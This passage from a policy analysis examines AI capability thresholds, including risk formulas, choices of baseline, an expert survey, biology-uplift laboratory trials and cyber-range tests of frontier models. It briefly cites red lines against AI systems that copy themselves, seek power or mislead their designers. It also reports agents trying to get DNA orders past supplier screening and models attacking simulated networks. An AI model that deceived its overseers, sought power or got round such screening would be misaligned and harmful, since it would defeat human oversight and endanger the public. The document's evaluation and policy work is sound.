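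For the state weapons programmes, Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. To assess how easily nuclear weapons might spread, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design one without access to classified information. This tested the intellectual part of the task without anyone building a bomb. A similar AI eval would test whether people of middling expertise can do, with the model's help, work that normally requires the best experts in the field.

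### Choosing the buffer and the safeguards

A safety margin has to cover more than errors in the test. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a margin that allows for three problems: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the testers may not have drawn out its best performance, and users may get around the safeguards. As an invented example, suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate and testers think later improvements could double whatever rate they measure. The developer should then act when the measured rate reaches 5%.

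Ziosi and colleagues found that companies' safety frameworks often leave out a safety margin. A company that waits until a test shows the full dangerous ability relies on the test being right and the safeguards being ready that day. Some safeguards take years to prepare, which is one of the main reasons for setting a threshold in advance.

The threat model also determines how strong the safeguards must be, because it identifies who would try to defeat them. Safeguards that would stop terrorists may be enough when the threat is a model advising a novice, but when the threat is a state weapons programme, they would have to withstand people with a government's resources. RAND, an American research organisation, has published guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of attackers, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew on them in their frameworks.

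Hacking abilities call for a different response, since the same model may help defenders more than attackers. Karnofsky suggests that developers study both effects closely before releasing the model widely or building a more powerful one. If a model could automate AI research, he would want protection against the best foreign intelligence services and a plan for detecting a model that seeks power against its developers' wishes. He would like researchers to broadly agree on the plan, but the science was still young when he wrote.

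### Starting from a tolerable risk

Karnofsky's method starts with abilities that look dangerous and doesn't require anyone to say exactly how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend deciding that first, as regulators in other industries do. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, the annual risk of death that each plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

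In this method, a regulator or company first sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Analysts then build a risk model by tracing the paths from an AI model's abilities to the harm and estimating how likely each step is. Finally, they look for the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the estimated harm would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

A simple risk model for the novice's adviser needs five quantities:

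- N is the number of attempted attacks per year.
- p₀ is the share of attempts that succeed without the AI model.
- p is the share that succeed with it.
- D is the number of deaths caused by a successful attack.
- R is the largest number of extra deaths per year that society will tolerate, on average.

The model's release adds N × (p − p₀) × D deaths in an average year. Setting this equal to R and solving for p gives the threshold:

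p = p₀ + R / (N × D)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people attempt 2 attacks a year, 0.1% of attempts succeed without the model, and each success kills 10,000 people. That is an average of 20 deaths a year. If society will tolerate up to 100 extra deaths a year, the success rate can rise by 100 / (2 × 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points, so the threshold is a success rate of 0.6%.

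Now suppose the analysts were wrong about the number of attempts:

| Attempts per year | Success rate at which the model crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 0.2 (one every five years) | 5.1% |

The highest of these thresholds is 34 times the lowest, although the AI model, the weapon and the tolerable number of deaths are the same in every row. A model that raised the success rate to 1% would need stronger safeguards if there were 20 attempts a year, but the developer could release it without them if there were one attempt every five years. Nobody has measured how many people would try to carry out such an attack if they had an AI adviser.

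An error in the number of deaths matters just as much, because the formula multiplies deaths by attempts. The model might also increase the number of attempts, since people who would otherwise have given up may think they can succeed. If its release raised attempts from 2 to 10 a year, the threshold would fall to 0.12%, barely above the success rate without AI.

The same arithmetic applies to a threshold chosen by judgement, such as the primer's example of a 10% success rate for novices. If a model gave novices that rate, two attempts a year would cause 1,980 extra deaths on average, about 20 times the invented ceiling. A 10% threshold would keep average extra deaths within the ceiling only if people made about one attempt per decade. Someone who prefers 10% might have good reasons, such as expecting fewer deaths from each attack, but would have to state them.

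The tolerable number of deaths is also uncertain, but because it is a political choice. A review cited by Koessler and colleagues compared regulators' limits for accidents killing 1,000 people. British rules on transporting dangerous substances treated a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable. Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels set the limit at one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

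Regulators must also decide which harms count towards a limit. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. An AI regulator would similarly have to choose between one limit for all AI-assisted attacks and a separate limit for each kind of weapon. If every company had its own allowance of 100 deaths, the total allowed would grow with the number of companies.

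Given these uncertainties, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on those thresholds, rather than on the estimates alone, to decide whether a company may release a model. One advantage is that the thresholds can be made consistent across different kinds of harm. A company that sets them by feel may tolerate far more expected harm from hacking than from weapons without noticing. Estimating both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths, makes the difference visible.

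The method also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. In the example, a developer could raise its threshold from 0.6% to 5.1% just by assuming fewer attackers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each estimate one step of an attack, so that no single person can steer the total. They also consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit, since the people killed would be members of the public.

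Risk models for AI have become more detailed since then. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method in which analysts divide an attack into steps, estimate how each would go without AI, use test scores to judge how much a model would change it, and combine the results statistically. Researchers have applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Hacking is a sensible place to start because criminals attack computer networks constantly and leave evidence of how often they succeed. For rare catastrophes, analysts still have to fill many of the gaps in the evidence with expert judgement.

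### Extra risk compared with what?

The calculation measures marginal risk, counting only the deaths that the model adds. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure where AI worsens an existing danger. They would express the increase as an absolute amount, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A danger that AI would create, such as a system escaping human control, has no earlier level of risk to subtract.

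Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models. Someone with a search engine is a much weaker baseline than someone who already has a rival's latest model. The same model can therefore add a lot of risk by one comparison and almost none by another.

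A baseline that moves with every release can hide a growing total. Take the invented example again, with 2 attempts a year and a ceiling of 100 extra deaths. Suppose the developer compares each model with the one before it, and each raises the success rate by another 0.5 percentage points:

| Model | Success rate | Extra deaths per year compared with the previous model | Extra deaths per year compared with no AI |
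|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6% | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 1.1% | 100 | 200 |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 100 | 500 |
| Tenth | 5.1% | 100 | 1,000 |

Each release stays within the ceiling, but by the tenth release the yearly total is ten times what society agreed to tolerate. Ziosi and colleagues compare this to slowly boiling a frog and warn that it could happen across the industry if companies use each other's models as baselines.

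A company can still reasonably defend the moving baseline by arguing that holding back a new model protects nobody if anyone can already download a rival's equally capable one. That argument suits a single company deciding about a single release, but it is much weaker for a legislature, which can make rules for all the companies at once and so prevent the series of releases that raised the baseline.

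The Frontier Model Forum describes outcome-based thresholds, citing Meta's framework as an example. A developer using this approach lists outcomes it considers intolerable and assesses whether its model could "uniquely enable" a scenario that leads to one of them. Under a strict reading of "uniquely", a model that gives an attacker no more help than a competitor's model would never cross the threshold.

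Fixing the baseline at a date avoids the problem. Karnofsky does this in two of his candidates, comparing weapons programmes with the best expert teams of 2023 and the speed of AI research with its pace from 2022 to 2024. But a fixed baseline eventually goes out of date. If every model on the market can do something, a rule that still treats it as new may burden one developer without making anybody safer. A regulator could ask for comparisons with both a fixed and a current baseline, using the first to track the total increase since the fixed date and the second to judge what a particular release would add.

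A company might also expand the baseline to include models that it expects its rivals to release soon. Koessler and colleagues point out that every company could then justify acting recklessly because it expects the others to. They want whoever sets the threshold to define the baseline clearly.

### Who should draw the lines, and how many?

Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford surveyed experts about these choices in September and October 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that 166 of the 379 people they invited took part, though not all answered every question. Most of those invited belonged to an OECD network of experts from government, business, universities and civil society. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

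The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels of companies, governments, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

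The experts favoured basing capability thresholds on threat models (1.05), and gave weaker support to aligning them with risk thresholds (0.54). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because they doubted that anyone can estimate the risks reliably. This fits the advice of Koessler and colleagues, although Jonas Schuett worked on both projects. The experts disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by computation, but they agreed that computation alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

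Respondents from the private sector were neutral on average about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others leaned in favour (0.70). Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of making companies notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Only about a fifth of the respondents worked in the private sector, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain.

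The choice of safeguards seems to be the least settled part. The experts agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for a given level of capability (1.13). They also agreed that a company without adequate safeguards should pause development and deployment once a model crosses a capability threshold (0.83). Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied so. The survey is therefore better evidence of how experts would design thresholds than of whether they want them.

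Experts gave more support to a pause when the survey described the limit as a red line (1.27). Schuett and colleagues use this term for an ability that is unacceptable whatever safeguards the developer has. As examples, they cite five red lines that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in March 2024. Under these, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
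- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

Some of these are abilities and others are things a system might do, so a single kind of test could not cover them all.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, set two thresholds in their 2025 framework for managing the risks of advanced AI. A yellow line marks an early warning sign, and a red line marks an intolerable level of risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over the release. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment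 or both. If the lines are too close together, a single new model could cross both before anyone had prepared the safeguards.

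## Do tests show that AI helps people make biological or chemical weapons?

AI models now answer many questions about biology better than experts, and untrained people write better plans for laboratory work when a model helps them. But when researchers tested novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, using the models made no clear difference to how many finished the work. Much of the dispute over AI and biological weapons is about which of these results better predicts how much AI would help someone carry out a real attack.

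### Questions and computer tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has put the same questions to AI models and to people with doctorates or similar professional experience. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the experts scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first reached the experts' level in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. They are also up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting failed experiments, which is the help that the novice in the Carnegie Endowment's example lacks.

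SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built a test of the same skill from 322 questions about experiments with viruses. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices with a model's help scored 28%, higher than the experts but only about half what the latest models scored alone. Part of that gap may exist because the novices used older models. The rest suggests that novices often fail to get a good answer out of a model or don't recognise one.

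AI helped novices more in a test of a wider range of work. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave them eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with an AI model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Some models can also do the computer work themselves. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps. The agents wrote code for a laboratory robot, designed pieces of DNA, and tried to get orders past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous requests. Every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks. Liu and colleagues also ran one model's code on a real robot in three experiments, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly.

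Nearly all of this evidence is about biology. UK AISI found that models' chemistry scores were catching up fast, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial testing whether a model helps people make chemical weapons or a harmless substitute for them. OpenAI and Anthropic each combine chemical and biological weapons in one set of thresholds, so a regulator applying those thresholds to chemical weapons would have little more to rely on than models' scores on test questions.

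### Planning with and without a model

In early studies published by RAND and OpenAI in 2024, people completed written tasks about aspects of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. Later models seem to help more. In UK AISI's tests, non-experts using a model were almost five times as likely to write feasible instructions for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute confirmed in a laboratory that such instructions could work.

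UK AISI also reported that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. When the UK government announced the report, it made the stronger claim that these people could not previously have done the work. Outsiders will find this claim hard to judge without knowing how many similar novices would have succeeded with only the internet.

The AI developer Reflection describes the newest planning study in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus, some using Reflection's model Beam and others using Kimi K3, a rival model. Assessors checked each plan for 14 features it would need to succeed in a laboratory. The sample was small, one result was far out of line with the rest, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices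 material help. Low scores in both groups could support that conclusion, but a comparison between two models can't, because it doesn't show how novices would do without either.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested whether a model helps beginners with physical work, but with only ten participants. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the first large trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests,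 were off.

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Before the random assignment, everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI models. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no training in how to use it beyond safety, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Their five tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core series: keeping human cells alive and multiplying, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

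Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in growing cells was significant, but this comparison is less reliable because it excludes everyone who dropped out.

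The AI group generally got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, was one of the trial's two funders and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The team registered its main outcome before the work began, which would have made it hard to switch to a more flattering one later.

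### What the trial can exclude

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. At 40.4%, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished, but only four did. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices like these could do in eight weeks.

The study is much weaker evidence against a moderate effect. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6.

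If AI doubled the odds of success, which would raise a rate of 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would detect the effect only 36% of the time, by their calculation. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the trial would detect it 73% of the time. By the usual approximation, a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds would need around 900 people, six times as many as took part.

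Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than the main result.

What a regulator could conclude from this trial depends on how much uplift the law sets as the threshold for stronger safeguards. The pooled estimate suggests that these models fell below a fivefold uplift on a typical task, but the trial can't show whether they reached a twofold uplift. It also can't show whether novices using them would reach the 10% success rate that the Carnegie Endowment primer gives as an example, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%. The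 tasks were also only part of making a weapon.

The result was still a surprise. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters beforehand how many novices would complete the core sequence:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% |
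| Virology experts' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, of whom there were only 17, overestimated novices the most. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues defined a major outbreak as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

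### Why developers acted before the results

Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their safeguards months before anyone knew the trial's results. Anthropic's May 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 drew on another trial, in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said only that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold. In July, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that Google increased its precautions that year too.

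The companies acted on their doubts partly because their models now beat experts on biology questions, so the easier tests no longer reassured anyone. Only a laboratory trial might have done so, and such trials take too long. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the Active Site trial writes that four people worked on it full-time for over a year. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the novices were still in the laboratory.

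According to METR, the classifiers that companies recently built to block requests about weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

The novices used Opus 4 among other models, so the trial is some evidence that Anthropic's decision was a false alarm, at least for novices. But Anthropic had tested planning, while Active Site tested laboratory work, and the trial could easily miss a doubling of the odds. It therefore can't show that the precaution was unnecessary.

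Anthropic has since split its threshold into CB-1, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones. In 2026 the company judged that its models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, from June, puts Mythos 5 below CB-2 but warns that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It is harder to check that a model is below CB-2 than that it is below CB-1, because testers would need teams of experts, who are harder to recruit than novices, and a way to score research that nobody has done before.

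The phrase "cannot rule out" is a poor legal standard on its own. No test can rule out a capability completely, so a strict regulator could apply the phrase to almost any capable model. A company could also apply it selectively, treating doubt as enough to trigger a threshold when it has already built the required safeguards but asking for proof when the safeguards would be more expensive. A law would need to state how large an effect matters and how confident a developer must be that its model's effect is smaller.

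### Do the tests overstate the danger or understate it?

Critics who think the danger is exaggerated point to what the tests leave out. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, notes that an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, grow the organism, keep it stable and spread it, and that every step has to work. If an attack took seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the overall chance would be less than 1%. If a model made two of those steps certain, the overall chance would rise to only about 3%, but that is still four times as high. Whether the increase matters depends on how many people try.

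Few people seem to attempt a biological or chemical attack. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, those who want to carry one out rarely have the expertise and resources. This is reassuring only as long as expertise stays scarce, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears that AI will supply it to people who already have the motive.

The argument over tacit skill, the practical know-how that is hard to write down, is easier to test. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by working beside someone experienced. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that critics lump easy skills together with hard ones. They accept that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, but think a beginner can pick up basic techniques within weeks, even without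 supervision. The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be difficult without a teacher, but very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

Bad advice from the models may explain some of those failures. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which seemed to point to poor laboratory work. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. Many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right materials and a suitable method, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

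The higher figure may overstate the novices' practical skill, since those who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work. But choosing materials is a computer task, the kind of work at which models have improved fastest. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. They suggest that future trials with more advanced models could therefore find more uplift. No published laboratory trial appears to have tested this with 2026 models, though Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some.

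The choice of participants may also make a study understate the danger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. They also start closer to being able to make a weapon, so a smaller uplift might be enough. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

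### What a law could require on this evidence

The evidence is strong enough to support a duty to test and to report the results. The Active Site trial changed expert opinion and cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a leading developer. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cautions that uplift studies are too slow and expensive to replace quicker tests. A law could use both kinds of test. METR's post proposes laboratory trials about twice a year, each covering several models, with quicker tests for every release in between.

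Legislators could also decide in advance how to respond to a bad result. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 5% of people without it. The median estimate of the probability of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If such an outbreak cost $1 trillion, the extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion to the expected loss for that year. Safeguards that cost far less and removed a good part of the extra risk would pass the break-even test. The forecasters had misjudged the first trial, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but even a tenth of it, $400 million, would justify substantial spending on safeguards.

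There is also reasonable support for requiring developers to have safeguards ready before such a result, because safeguards take months to build and the next trial may come too late. One drawback is that models refuse some scientists' legitimate questions, though developers can reduce these refusals with practice. The evidence doesn't support a general ban on models that do well on biology questions, because many models now do and the only large laboratory trial found no significant effect.

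Someone other than the developers could run the trials. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. That sum would pay for dozens of trials like Active Site's. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, so Parliament would have to decide how far the lab can judge the companies that help fund it.

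Testing every six months works only if the developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after a trial shows that the model helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Developers can't do this once they have released an open model, so the law would have to require stronger evidence before release.

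## Do tests show that AI can carry out serious cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks are the easiest to test of the harms that people fear from AI. A tester can build a copy of a company's computer network, let a model attack it from start to finish, and wipe the machines afterwards, whereas nobody can test a biological attack by asking a volunteer to release a virus. Success is also easy to judge, because the model either takes control of the network or it doesn't. Criminals and governments constantly attack real networks, so investigators can compare the test results with real attacks. If a regulator can't make a capability threshold work for cyberattacks, it is unlikely to make one work for rarer harms.

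### From single puzzles to whole networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden data. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

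Each challenge tests a particular skill, but a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

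Another range, "Cooling Tower", includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment, which makes it closer to the attacks on power and water plants that Karnofsky worried about. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial systems. In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

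One success is enough to show that a model can do the task, but ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%, so luck could explain the newer version's better score on The Last Ones.

These ranges were easier targets than many real networks. They had no active defenders, and the models started with network access and were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside, but that its ability to attack well-defended ones was uncertain. The tests may also have understated its ability, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and the model was still making progress as it approached the limit.

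### How fast is the ability growing?

To measure progress, AISI uses a separate set of shorter tasks and assigns each one the time a human expert would need. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, leaves open whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

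The measurements are least reliable for the best models. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer, and the new models completed nearly all of them under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI kept low to compare models over time. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate how long a task they could complete.

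The general pace is better established. If any one model is left out of the data from before Mythos Preview, the estimated doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. This is good evidence that the length of self-contained tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months, but it doesn't show that success against defended networks grows at the same rate.

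### A hardened network

AISI needed a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones, so it spent five months building one called "Zero Energy", with help from a security company and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority. The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

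On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had done so. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the time and cost:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
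|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, which would still be very high against a network with no planted weakness.

The result has important limits. A setup error put the models closer to the internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The test is therefore better evidence of what they can do after getting a foothold than of how they would get one. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. It was also small, without the cloud services that most organisations use, and AISI had switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. OpenAI's safeguards were also off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security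 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that it gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, it scored 52%, up from 51%. These results suggest that tests on simulated networks without defenders may show rapid progress in the skills they require while failing to measure evasion, which has hardly improved.

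Other limits of the tests may make them understate what AI can do. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and thinks a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve them. Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, and that the newest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks on their own.

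Even a low success rate could matter, because an attacker can try many targets. If, hypothetically, a model broke into only one network in a hundred and each attempt cost $168, each break-in would cost the attacker $16,800 on average. A criminal might consider that a good investment even if a tester would call the model unreliable.

### What companies did when their models got this good

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it considered the model too powerful. The company launched a cybersecurity initiative, Project Glasswing, at the same time. Outsiders disagreed about how much of an advance the model was, and governments wanted an independent assessment. According to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood,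 AISI had early access to the model and years of results from earlier ones, so it could compare them on the same tests.

OpenAI has a written threshold for this situation. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates hacking ability, and the two levels that matter here are "High" and "Critical". In February 2026 the company released the first model that it treated as High. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

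- Without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and develop working attacks that use them.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model was Critical. OpenAI now claimed to have positive evidence, whereas Anthropic's 2025 decision on biological weapons had rested on uncertainty.

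Astra's perfect score on a public test is weaker evidence than its results in OpenAI's expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis by a technology consultancy. The newer flaws may have been harder, but a gap this wide is a good reason to distrust the perfect score. In the expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them, which it couldn't have done from memory.

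A regulator applying OpenAI's wording could have defended either verdict on whether this amounts to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular found that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets." The two findings may be compatible, since the testers probably used different targets and may define "hardened" differently. Zero Energy later gave better support for the second condition, because the models received only a goal and worked out how to reach it themselves, though in a simulation.

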